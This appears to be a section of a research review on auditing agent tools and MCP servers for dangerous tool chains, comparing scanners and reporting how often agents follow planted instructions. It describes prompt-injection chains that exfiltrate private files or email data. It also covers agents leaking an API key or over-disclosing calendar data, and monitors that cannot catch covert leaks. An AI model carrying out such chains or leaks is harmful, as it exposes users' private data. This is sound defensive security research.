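The scanner is now called Agent Scan. According to Snyk's documentation, it searches the user's computer for the configuration files of known agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and lists the MCP servers in them. It connects to each server and requests its tool descriptions, without needing the server's source code. Then it runs some checks locally and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest of the analysis.

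To get descriptions from a server that runs on the user's machine, the scanner has to start it, which means running whatever command the configuration contains. A hostile configuration could therefore do damage during the audit. Agent Scan asks permission before starting each such server, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar ones in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

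A newer Snyk product avoids this risk. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the product identifies local servers by matching them to a catalogue of servers that the company has already assessed, and contacts only remote ones. If a local server isn't in the catalogue, the product lists it without assessing its risk. The documentation describes scores from 0 to 1,000 for each server, including separate scores for untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue. The documentation doesn't explain how, or whether, the product combines these scores across an agent's whole set of tools.

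### What each audit needs

The methods differ most in what an auditor must have before starting.

| | SCAN-MCP | ChainFuzzer's chain extraction | Toxic flow analysis with Agent Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Tool descriptions | Helpful, but the model writes its own summaries | Required | Required |
| Running system | Only to confirm a report | Not needed | Needed to obtain the descriptions |
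| Scope | One MCP server | One agent application | The servers in a user's configuration |

With source code, an auditor can find things that descriptions are unlikely to mention, such as a command filter that ignores the contents of files. But the operator of a remote server may keep its code private, leaving only the methods that use descriptions. Those methods depend on accurate and complete descriptions, and Zha and colleagues found that descriptions are often neither.

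Zha and colleagues suggest that marketplaces run SCAN-MCP when they list or update a server, and that developers run it in their routine tests. Both have the code and can repeat the audit after every change, but they don't know which other servers a user will connect to the same agent. Someone still has to examine the combination on the user's side.

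## What have these audits found, and how often were they right?

Most of the tool chains that audits reported worked when researchers ran them. On a sample of 100 MCP servers, analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains that SCAN-MCP reported. That figure measures precision on a small sample, and nobody yet knows what share of all real chains such an audit finds.

The published totals range from 106 to 27,123, but they count different things. One counts tools that work as intended. Some count reports that nobody has tested, which are much weaker evidence than flaws an analyst has reproduced.

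### SCAN-MCP's reports

Zha and colleagues collected 17,972 projects from GitHub and four online marketplaces between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates and projects that had no working link, no recognisable MCP server or no tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports about these servers, of which 18,701 concerned a single tool and 8,422 (31%) a chain.

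Nearly all of these reports are untested, and some repeat others. The researchers grouped the 8,422 chain reports by project version, final tool and type of flaw, which left 6,848 groups, and even those may not all be separate defects. About half of the chain reports (4,178) concerned access control, which includes tools that can open files they shouldn't. Another 2,285 concerned injection, in which a tool runs something a caller put in its input.

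To check how many reports were right, the researchers tried to reproduce every report about 100 randomly chosen servers. The sample had the same mix of marketplaces and programming languages as the whole collection.

| | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 130 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Chains | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
| Total | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may also be correct.

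The researchers also checked whether the 19 confirmed chains needed more than one tool. For each chain, they called only the last tool, from the same clean starting state and with the same privileges. They tried ordinary, repeated and encoded inputs, and none reproduced the effect. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the earlier calls as well as the last one. A tester who tried only the last tool would probably have missed all 19 chains.

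The 95% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 reports. Even if they were all independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. The 19 chains also came from only nine servers, so some of them probably share a cause.

The sample also differs from the full collection. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all the chain reports but none of the 20 that the analysts tested. SCAN-MCP reported 0.83 chains per server overall but 0.20 per server in the sample. Taking 95% of 8,422 therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many real chains there are. Zha and colleagues say the full totals indicate risk and don't measure how common the flaws are.

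The collection was also more than a year old when the results came out in November 2026. MCP servers can change without changing their names, a problem covered by the census *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). Servers in production may also differ substantially from their registry entries, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers reachable over the internet. Zha and colleagues analysed copies of public code, not live servers, so their totals describe what was public in mid-2025.

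### Browse, click, upload

One confirmed chain involves a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Its tools include ones for opening a page, clicking on something and uploading a file. SCAN-MCP reported that an agent could open an attacker's website, click the site's file-selection button and upload a private file from the user's computer. When Zha and colleagues ran the chain in isolation, the file arrived at the attacker's address.

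Opening a page and clicking on it determine where the file will go, and the upload call determines which file is sent. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to any one of these tools, because the first two seem to affect only the browser and the third is supposed to upload files.

When the researchers reported the problem to the vendor of a widely used browser server, the vendor at first considered it outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, an update fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file locations. The vendor had to change only one of the three tools to break the chain.

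### Other scanners on the same servers

Zha and colleagues ran four other methods on the same 100 servers. Three were Semgrep, which checks code against a set of rules; AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model; and Cisco's mcp-scanner. For the fourth, they gave SCAN-MCP's main language model the raw code and asked it to find flaws, without SCAN-MCP's other steps.

| Method | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Overall precision |
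|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.7% |
| Model with raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | None reported | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | None reported | 19.1% |
| mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | None reported | 0% |

The three existing scanners examine tools one at a time, at least in the settings used here, so they could not report a chain. Mcp-scanner also had a different purpose, which was to check whether each tool's code matches its description. Semgrep's false alarms included dangerous calls that no input could reach, and AI-Infra-Guard flagged ordinary error messages as leaks. The model given the raw code sometimes proposed chains of unrelated tools.

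The team that built SCAN-MCP also judged the results, although it applied the same test to every method. Its main model was Grok-4-fast, which newer models outperform, so just giving a model the code may work better now than it did in these tests.

SCAN-MCP had the best precision, but the other methods found many flaws that it missed. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and the model with the raw code found 44 such flaws. SCAN-MCP found 105, so the 100 servers contained at least 149 real single-tool flaws, and SCAN-MCP found at most about 70% of them. It did better on chains, finding all six that the model found and 13 more.

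### What the filters throw away

SCAN-MCP discards many of its model's suggestions because the code doesn't support them. To see whether the filters also remove real problems, Zha and colleagues switched them off and tested every additional report.

| | With filters | Without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 150 | 519 |
| Confirmed flaws | 124 | 168 |
| Confirmed chains | 19 | 27 |
| Precision | 82.67% | 32.37% |

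Every flaw the analysts had confirmed with the filters on also appeared with them off, so the filters had removed 44 real flaws, including eight chains. SCAN-MCP found 19 of at least 27 chains, so its recall for chains was also at most about 70%.

Switching off the filters uncovered more flaws, but only about one in eight of the 369 added reports was real. A marketplace that screens thousands of servers could hardly check every report by hand, but a company about to connect one server to its payroll might reasonably choose to see the longer list. The search tools for Java involve a similar trade-off, since the more selective ones generally find fewer of the real chains.

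Removing the code slices worsened SCAN-MCP's results more than removing the filters did. Without the slices, it made 215 reports, of which the analysts confirmed 46, and it reported no chains.

### Chains that an agent carried out

Zha's team called the tools directly, while Wu and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.1 carry out the chains in 20 open-source applications, each with at least 2,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity). ChainFuzzer identified 2,388 candidate chains, and for 2,213 of them it found a request that got the agent to carry out the whole chain five times in a row.

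ChainFuzzer next introduced hostile test inputs and recorded whether they reached the dangerous operation. It confirmed 365 distinct flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the flaws (83%) needed more than one tool. The most common kinds let an attacker make the application run the attacker's command (121), send a request to an address of the attacker's choice (97) or run the attacker's code (79). The whole test took 68 hours.

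"Confirmed" means something slightly different for ChainFuzzer than for SCAN-MCP. SCAN-MCP's analysts had to observe the predicted effect. ChainFuzzer also looked for an effect when testing injected code and database queries, but for commands it only required the hostile input to reach the function that runs them.

How serious these cases are also depends on who the attacker was. In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile input came from the agent's own user. That is a serious problem if a company runs the agent on its own machines and lets strangers use it, but much less serious on a personal computer, where the user can usually run commands anyway. In the other 140 cases, the input came from outside content such as a web page, as in indirect prompt injection. But even then, ChainFuzzer had written the user's request to lead the agent through the chain, which is help that an attacker who can only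 plant text doesn't have.

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the candidate chains by hand, ten from each application. They judged 714 of the 740 links correct, including every link in 183 of the chains (91.5%). A correct link means that data can pass from one tool to the next as predicted, but a chain of correct links may still be harmless. Dividing the 365 flaws by the 2,388 candidates would not give a precision figure either, because several chains may expose the same flaw.

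The sampled chains had 3.7 links on average. SCAN-MCP stops at three, so it would have missed many chains of this kind.

Flaws that need several tools made up 83% of ChainFuzzer's confirmed findings but 15% of SCAN-MCP's. The choice of software probably explains much of this difference. The applications ChainFuzzer tested had about 50 tools each, compared with about nine for the servers in Zha's collection, and Wu and colleagues chose agents that combine tools. They also used a weaker test of whether a flaw needs a chain. When they switched off the step that extracts chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws, the same as the number of single-tool flaws in the full run. This doesn't show what the last tool in each chain could do alone.

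### Tools that could take part in a leak

In a census called MCP-SEC, Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and counted those that could fill one of the three roles in a data leak. They did not count complete chains.

| Role | Example | Tools confirmed by running them |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Search social media posts | 487 |
| Privacy access | Read a chat history | 406 |
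| Network access | Send an email | 190 |

The last column adds up to more than the 1,062 tools confirmed in all, because 19 tools fill more than one role.

A language model first read the tool descriptions on each server and flagged 5,666 tools, 46% of the total. The researchers then had Cursor, an AI code editor, call the flagged tools. Where they could, they planted marked test data, such as a made-up secret, and checked whether the tool read it or sent it out. Three reviewers checked the model's labels at both stages and settled disagreements by majority vote. They confirmed 1,062 tools, 8.7% of all tools and 19% of those flagged.

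The gap between 5,666 and 1,062 includes both wrong labels and tools that nobody could test, so the share of flags that were wrong may be lower than four in five. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for instance because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on databases or other software that would have taken too long to set up for so many servers, and several didn't run reliably even when set up correctly.

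The census measures only what tools can do, so even the 1,062 confirmed tools do not count as flaws. A tool that reads a private file when asked, for example, is working as intended.

The census shows that complete leaks are likely to arise across servers rather than within one. It found at least one tool with a relevant role on 370 servers (27%), but only two servers had tools for all three roles. An audit that looked at one server at a time would therefore find almost no complete leaks among the confirmed tools. But a user who installs a search server, a file server and an email server has all three roles covered.

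This is also the only one of these studies that reports recall for its dangerous-tool labels. The model found 98% of the tools that reviewers assigned to a role based on the tools' descriptions. But the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before they decided, so they may have missed some of the same tools the model missed.

### Why a dangerous operation is not yet a finding

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source agent projects and published the results in October 2026. It found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command, deleting a file or contacting another computer. Agents need these operations to be useful, so the count is weak evidence of how many of the projects are unsafe.

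AgentSecGraph found evidence that outside data could influence 9,821 of the operations (41%). It found a possible guard, such as a list of permitted values, for 3,075 operations (13%). The remaining operations may have guards too, because the program can miss a check elsewhere in the project.

Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 of the projects under controlled conditions, sometimes with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous effect.

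| Outcome | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 1 |
| Pending, with disclosure still under way | 1 |
| Guarded, and not a vulnerability under the tested conditions | 20 |

In the guarded cases, the code did what AgentSecGraph had predicted, but a check or a restriction on its use kept it from being a vulnerability. An auditor who didn't examine the guards would have raised 20 false alarms here, whether they reported every sink or only those that an agent's input can reach.

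To call a sink a vulnerability, an auditor has to show that an attacker can influence its input and that the guards don't prevent harm. The auditor must also show that the attack lets the attacker do something they weren't already allowed to do, which depends on how people use the software. The same command tool may be acceptable on a programmer's own laptop but dangerous on a shared server.

One in 22 is not an estimate of how many sensitive operations are vulnerable, because Cui didn't choose the cases at random and language models had helped decide which ones to look at early. Cui gives this as one reason for not reporting precision or recall. In a smaller test on nine other cases, a bare list of sinks preserved 20% of the security-relevant details and none of the five known guards, while AgentSecGraph's full output preserved 91% of the details and all five guards.

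### Flaws inside single tools

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched single tools for ordinary flaws that exist whether or not other tools are present. Their program, also called VIPER-MCP, looks for three types of flaw: running an attacker's command, contacting an address the attacker chose, and opening files outside the permitted folder. It traces data through a tool's code, then tests whether a language model, given a suitable request, will trigger the flaw.

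One audit of 39,884 MCP server projects found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Each one produced a visible effect when an agent called the tool. By publication, 67 had received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

That is one new vulnerability for every 376 projects, whereas Zha and colleagues confirmed 105 single-tool flaws on just 100 servers. The two teams probably used different definitions, since the software can't have differed that much. Sun and colleagues leave out any tool meant to be powerful, such as one that runs whatever command it receives, while Zha and colleagues count such a tool as a flaw if it doesn't restrict its input. VIPER-MCP's total also includes only new vulnerabilities of three types, and each had to work through an agent. Anyone who quotes a rate of vulnerable servers should therefore say what counts as vulnerable.

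Sun and colleagues also tested their program against a set of known flaws, which none of the chain studies did. They assembled 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged free of the three types.

| Program | False alarms on 130 sound servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| Cisco's scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |

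The 7.7% miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, because VIPER-MCP had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to types of flaw that it doesn't cover, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers. It missed about 16% of those. That is still far lower than the other two programs' miss rates, although a fair comparison would exclude the 67 servers from their rates too.

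Cisco's scanner did poorly in both studies, but for different reasons. In this study, it worked mainly from tool descriptions, which don't show how a tool handles its input. In Zha's comparison, it read the code but looked for mismatches between the code and the description.

### What remains unknown about recall

Java researchers can test their tools on the known chains in ysoserial and Gleipner. Nobody tested these audits of agent tools on a comparable set, and Zha and colleagues say they can't give an overall recall figure without one. The ceiling of about 70% for SCAN-MCP is based only on flaws that some other method found, so it leaves out any kind of chain that every method missed.

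A program with high precision can still miss most vulnerabilities. In ordinary Python code, CodeQL, a widely used program for tracing data, found 10.8% of the known vulnerabilities in a collection called PyVul. Of two similar programs, Bandit found 5.3% and PySA found none. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), which reports these results, describes such programs as precise but poor at finding vulnerabilities. VIPER-MCP is built on CodeQL, with many added rules for MCP servers, so results can depend heavily on the rules and the test set.

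The audits' results also depend on the language model. Sun and colleagues reran VIPER-MCP on the 130 vulnerable servers with 25 pairings of five models. Depending on the pairing, it triggered a flaw on between 0 and 88 servers, compared with 120 for the version in the main test, which used GPT-5.4. The lowest scores came from a model that refused to help write the tests. An audit may therefore find nothing because of the model it used, even if the tools have flaws.

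Researchers have begun to build reference sets that could help test audits. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, which two of its authors selected from public records and project discussions. An auditor could use these to measure what share of known server flaws an audit finds, though people tend to report flaws that are easy to notice. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios. In 200 of them, an attacker's content reaches or influences a sensitive tool. TaintBench is meant to test programs that track data in a running agent, and its labels record whether the content had an influence, not whether harm followed.

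Zha and colleagues suggest building an artificial set of servers with labelled chains, much as Kreyssig and Bartel did for Java. Researchers could then count how many of the labelled chains an audit finds, but the set could include only the kinds of chain its designers had thought of.

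## Which harmful combinations do these audits miss?

These audits miss some harmful combinations because the auditing software can't analyze all the code involved. They miss others because the harm depends on circumstances that a list of dangerous operations doesn't describe. Better engineering could fix many of the gaps in code coverage, but adding operations to the list would help much less when the harm depends on circumstances.

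### A leaked key with no attacker

A developer asks a coding agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service. The agent copies the file with one tool and runs Git with another, which makes the key public. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

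Both requests came from the developer, and both tools worked correctly. An audit that looks for a path from an attacker's input would find no source here. Invariant Labs' data-leak pattern, for example, requires a tool that reads untrusted content. Many coding agents have such a tool, so the pattern might well produce a warning, but it would be about an attack through a web page or a message. Removing that tool would clear the warning, but this leak would still be possible.

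*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules when an agent calls its tools, also argues in general terms that a permitted read can put a secret in the model's context and an ordinary message can then leak it.

If an auditor stopped requiring an attacker and listed publishing as a sink, the audit would flag a step that the developer usually wants. In a harmless version of the same case, the configuration file only turns on more detailed error reports. The tools, their order and the destination are the same, so only the file's contents make the last step harmful. An auditor who examines the tools before anyone uses them doesn't have the file.

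Even the contents of a message may not show whether sending it is harmful. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, sharing accurate data can still violate someone's privacy if the data goes to the wrong recipient, is used for the wrong purpose or is shared without the person's consent. For example, a salary figure that belongs in a message to the payroll office would be a leak in a message to the whole company.

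Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of both versions under several kinds of protection. A sandbox with fixed rules allowed both publications, including the one with the key. Another program worked out from the tools' code what they could do and applied a policy. It blocked the leak and allowed the harmless version, but once the key was present, it refused every operating-system command, even harmless ones. The researchers supplied the policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a program could have recognised the danger unaided.

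A series of tool calls can look harmless until the last call. Harm can also build up gradually. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 attempts, while one using Gemma-4 never did.

A tool graph can record that calendar entries may reach an outgoing message, but not how much has already been sent. A guard that kept a running total of what had been sent stopped every case and blocked none of 120 harmless runs, so better engineering can fix this particular problem.

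### Influence without copied text

Outside content can change what an agent does even if none of its words reach the sink. Suppose an agent reads reviews of two suppliers and then orders from one of them. A false review may determine which supplier the agent chooses, even though no part of the review appears in the order.

*Ghost in the Agent* calls influence implicit when outside content affects the agent's call but none of that content reaches the sink's input. To test for it, one replaces the content with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still make the same call with the same input. If not, the content influenced the call. Influence is explicit when some of the content does reach the sink's input, even if the model has shortened, translated or reworded it, as when a research agent paraphrases part of a web page in its report.

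Both explicit and implicit influence can be delayed. In the paper's example, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory. Days later, the user asks for a report on operations, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes its figures. A log of the later session shows only an ordinary retrieval and report.

ChainFuzzer and SCAN-MCP can miss implicit influence because they rely on data passing from one tool to another. In the supplier example, the order may contain only a supplier number and a quantity, so the programs might not link the review tool to the ordering tool. Toxic flow analysis avoids this by assuming that anything in the context can affect any later call. But it then warns about every agent with the relevant tools, even if the content is unlikely to have any effect.

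Delayed influence is easier to represent because a tool graph can connect the tool that saves a note to the tool that retrieves it. An auditor who trusts the agent's memory because the agent wrote it could still miss this influence. The example settings in *Ghost in the Agent* list memory retrieval as a source, along with web searches and incoming email.

### How well can a program detect influence?

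TaintBench is designed to measure this, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, no untrusted source influences a sensitive tool call. That half includes 140 scenarios in which the agent uses both an untrusted source and a sensitive tool, and 14 more in which its output covers the same topic as the source without drawing on it. A program that flags every sensitive tool call that follows an untrusted source would therefore raise many false alarms.

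Two of the researchers reviewed all 400 scenarios and fixed the labels before comparing any programs. They ran each scenario five times with agents based on GPT-4.1-mini and counted a scenario as flagged if a program raised an alarm in at least three runs.

NeuroTaint's developers compared it with FIDES, a system from Microsoft. NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run. For each sensitive call, it compares the input with earlier outside content, looking for shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call without that content. NeuroTaint also attaches a record of origin to anything the agent saves, so it can recognise the material in a later session.

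| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit influence within one session | 130 | 122 (94%) | 86 (66%) |
| Implicit influence | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 (93%) | 5 (17%) |
| No influence (false alarms) | 200 | 16 (8%) | 106 (53%) |

Overall, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the influences and FIDES 54%. Of the scenarios they flagged, 92.1% and 50.5% respectively were real.

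The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it to block risky calls while an agent is running, using labels for how secret and how trustworthy the data is, rather than to work out afterwards which text caused which call. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how the researchers who ran the comparison connected it to those frameworks. They also built TaintBench around the types of influence that NeuroTaint is meant to find.

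NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with the source, so it can't reliably distinguish similarity from influence. Some of the implicit cases may be easier to detect than the definition suggests. In the paper's main example, a search result leads an agent to send its findings to an outside address. The address comes from the search result, so comparing the wording could have found part of the connection.

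The test didn't include SCAN-MCP, ChainFuzzer or toxic flow analysis, so it gives no miss rates for audits of tool sets. NeuroTaint couldn't replace such an audit, because it finds only influence that occurred in a recorded run. Like the audits, it depends on lists of sources and sinks, although users can add to the default lists.

### Tools on other servers

Zha and colleagues left chains that span servers for future work because tools on different servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts or login details, which makes the chains harder to analyse and reproduce. This is a large omission if, as the MCP-SEC census suggests, most complete leaks need several servers.

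An audit of the user's configuration can at least include all the servers, but it often has to work without their code. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find possible MCP servers. They contacted 28,715 addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100 confirmed servers, 99 were real MCP servers.

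A chain can run through a remote server into another company's systems, which neither the user nor the server's operator can inspect. Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 servers in detail, and 81 of them connected users to accounts on other services.

Publishing the code only partly solves the problem, because the operator may be running a different version. Adam and colleagues suggest remote attestation, in which trusted hardware confirms which program a computer is running. Without attestation, an auditor has to trust that the operator is running the published code.

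Tool descriptions are a poor substitute for the code. Adam and colleagues modified a tool that writes files so that it also reported each use and the file's size to an outside service. Its description still mentioned only writing a file, so an audit based on descriptions would have had no reason to label the tool as one that sends data out.

Even an accurate audit of a remote server may be out of date within days. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) that responded in one round of testing were unreachable about three days later. Operators can also change tools after a user has approved them, and a small change can make a previously unusable chain work.

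### Unsupported languages and code that doesn't exist yet

Audits miss some risky capabilities because the auditing program can't read the language a server is written in. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested their auditing program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code analysis searches for known words and patterns, such as a call that starts another program. It found risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it couldn't read JavaScript.

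This would be a serious gap in practice. Of the 10,121 servers in Zha's collection, 5,771 contained TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, and 651 contained JavaScript itself.

Huang and colleagues' program can also run a server in an isolated environment, send it hostile inputs and record what it does to the operating system. This method works regardless of the server's programming language. It detected all nine servers, but only in the sense that it found some risky capability in each. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated software packages, so the scores seem to reflect the servers' shared behaviour more than their particular flaws. The test included no safe servers, so its results can't show how often the program raises false alarms.

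An audit that supports several languages may not work equally well in all of them. AgentSecGraph uses the structure of Python code to trace data, but for JavaScript and TypeScript it relies on a weaker, text-based method. SCAN-MCP can parse ten languages, but the 20 chains that analysts tested all came from Python or TypeScript servers. They tested none from Go, even though chains made up 39% of SCAN-MCP's reports for Go, a larger share than for any other main language.

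Coverage also varies with the type of operation. Cui reports that AgentSecGraph found evidence of outside influence for 84% of the operations that write files, 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser operations. Cui warns that these figures don't measure how dangerous each type is. The browser figure is probably low partly because the program couldn't trace many connections. Browsers can be part of a real chain, as Zha and colleagues showed when their agent's tools uploaded a private file to a website.

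Other code is missing when the audit runs. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN-MCP can miss tools when a server generates code while running or chooses a function by a name it receives as data. It can also miss behaviour inside a remote database or a precompiled library.

An auditor who can see that a tool contacts a website may still not know the tool's effect, which can depend on the exact address. Adam and colleagues point out that an agent with private data in its context might safely read a social media post but not publish one. Both actions can use the same site, so a label such as "network access" doesn't distinguish them.

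### Which gaps would better engineering close?

Supporting more languages and chains across servers would mostly take more engineering. Audits that run a server can find behaviour that isn't visible in its code, but only if the test inputs trigger it. Access to a remote server's code depends on its operator as much as on the auditor. Nobody has measured the audits' overall recall, so nobody knows how many harmful combinations they miss because of each gap.

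Longer lists of sinks would also help, and Cui still recommends such lists as a practical way to find code that deserves attention. But a longer list can't by itself distinguish publishing a project from publishing a key. An auditor who lists every tool that could reveal information will get warnings about most of an agent's ordinary work.

Pandey and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for one type of harm. They imagine a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. Slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers slot 10 if the user's other commitment is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Each message mentions only a free slot, but the choice of slot depends on the secret.

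Their rule compares two runs of the agent. If the task and the information the agent may use are the same in both runs, what it discloses must also be the same. The two scheduling runs together break this rule, but a single run can't, because it always matches itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, however capable it is, and misses every violation of this kind.

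They also tested nine language models as monitors. Given the steps of one run at a time, eight models never objected in 30 trials. The ninth objected in three, and in one of 30 trials with a harmless control. Given both runs together, eight models found the violation in all 30 trials and the other found it in 17.

This kind of leak may be rare. Pandey and colleagues looked for it in 80 runs of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis appeared to find a hidden signal, but the program had counted a difference in wording. They checked the messages and found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions.

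The proof concerns monitors that watch an agent run, so it doesn't apply directly to an audit of the tools. An audit can correctly report that calendar data could influence an outgoing message. But it would report the same path for an assistant that always offers the earliest free slot and reveals nothing about the interview, because the two cases differ in how the model uses the data.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that detecting such leaks requires either accepting false alarms or comparing several runs, during use or in separate tests. Because models vary from run to run, a difference between two runs may be due to chance, and even many comparisons give only statistical evidence. Someone also has to specify what the agent may reveal for each purpose, which the researchers say can take substantial human judgment. The auditor would have needed such a specification in the case of the published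 key.

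## If a chain is possible, will the model carry it out?

An audit can correctly report a path from a stranger's text to a dangerous tool that the agent may never follow. The tools determine whether the path exists, while how often an agent follows it depends on the model, the task and the text the model reads. A working Java gadget chain runs every time the application receives the right bytes, but a tool chain runs only with some probability. The analysts who confirmed SCAN-MCP's chains didn't measure that probability, because they called the tools themselves.

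### Ten chains, ten attempts each

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent would carry out ten chains. They picked ten popular tools for each of the three roles in a data leak. Nine of the chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth took all three from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, the researchers planted instructions in outside content and then gave Cursor a routine request that made its agent read that content. They counted an attempt as a success only if private data reached the intended recipient. Cursor ran every tool without asking for approval.

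Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, but the data got out in only 36 of the 100 attempts. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times. Two others worked six and seven times, and the rest four times or fewer. The planted text entered the model's context in every attempt, so the failures came afterwards, when the agent didn't complete the steps.

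Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how closely the tools are related, and the one chain that never worked joined very unrelated tools. The other results fit this explanation less well. The Microsoft 365 chain used three closely related mail tools and worked in three of ten attempts, while a chain made from a browser, the settings of a desktop-control program and a note-taking service worked in seven of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could also be chance.

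### The same chain with other models

The researchers then tested the most reliable chain with seven models in five clients, the applications in which people run a model. They tried each of three versions of the planted text five times in every available combination of model and client. The totals below include all of these attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
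| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 53 | 71% |
| Cursor's default "Auto" model | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75 | 11 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 0 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that each model behaves similarly across clients. But GPT-4.1 leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in only three of 60 in the other four clients. Someone who had tested GPT-4.1 only in Cursor, where it leaked once, would have badly underestimated the risk in Codex.

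The two zeros are good results, but they don't show that the chain can't run. No leaks in 75 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.9%. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, at least one of *k* attempts will work with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at 3.9% an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. The 75 attempts also used only three texts, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a fourth.

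The wording of a request can greatly affect whether the agent carries out a chain. On 200 sampled chains, ChainFuzzer's initial requests led the agent through the whole chain in 27.05% of runs, and its revised requests did so in 95.45%. A low rate with the initial wording is therefore not an upper bound. However, these requests came from the agent's own user, and an attacker who plants text usually can't revise what the user asks.

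Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison that bears more directly on attackers. They took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed and tried to trigger each one five times, either repeating one hostile input or varying it. The repeated input worked in 18.2% of attempts and the varied ones in 88.6%. The second figure is probably too high for flaws in general, because ChainFuzzer had already triggered every flaw in the sample. But both methods had the same number of attempts, so the gain came from varying the input and not just from trying again.

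### Resistance in 2026

Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, and the best of them follow planted instructions much less often. Laboratories now publish measurements of this in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both Astra's training and the test, so Astra may do less well against attackers that work differently.

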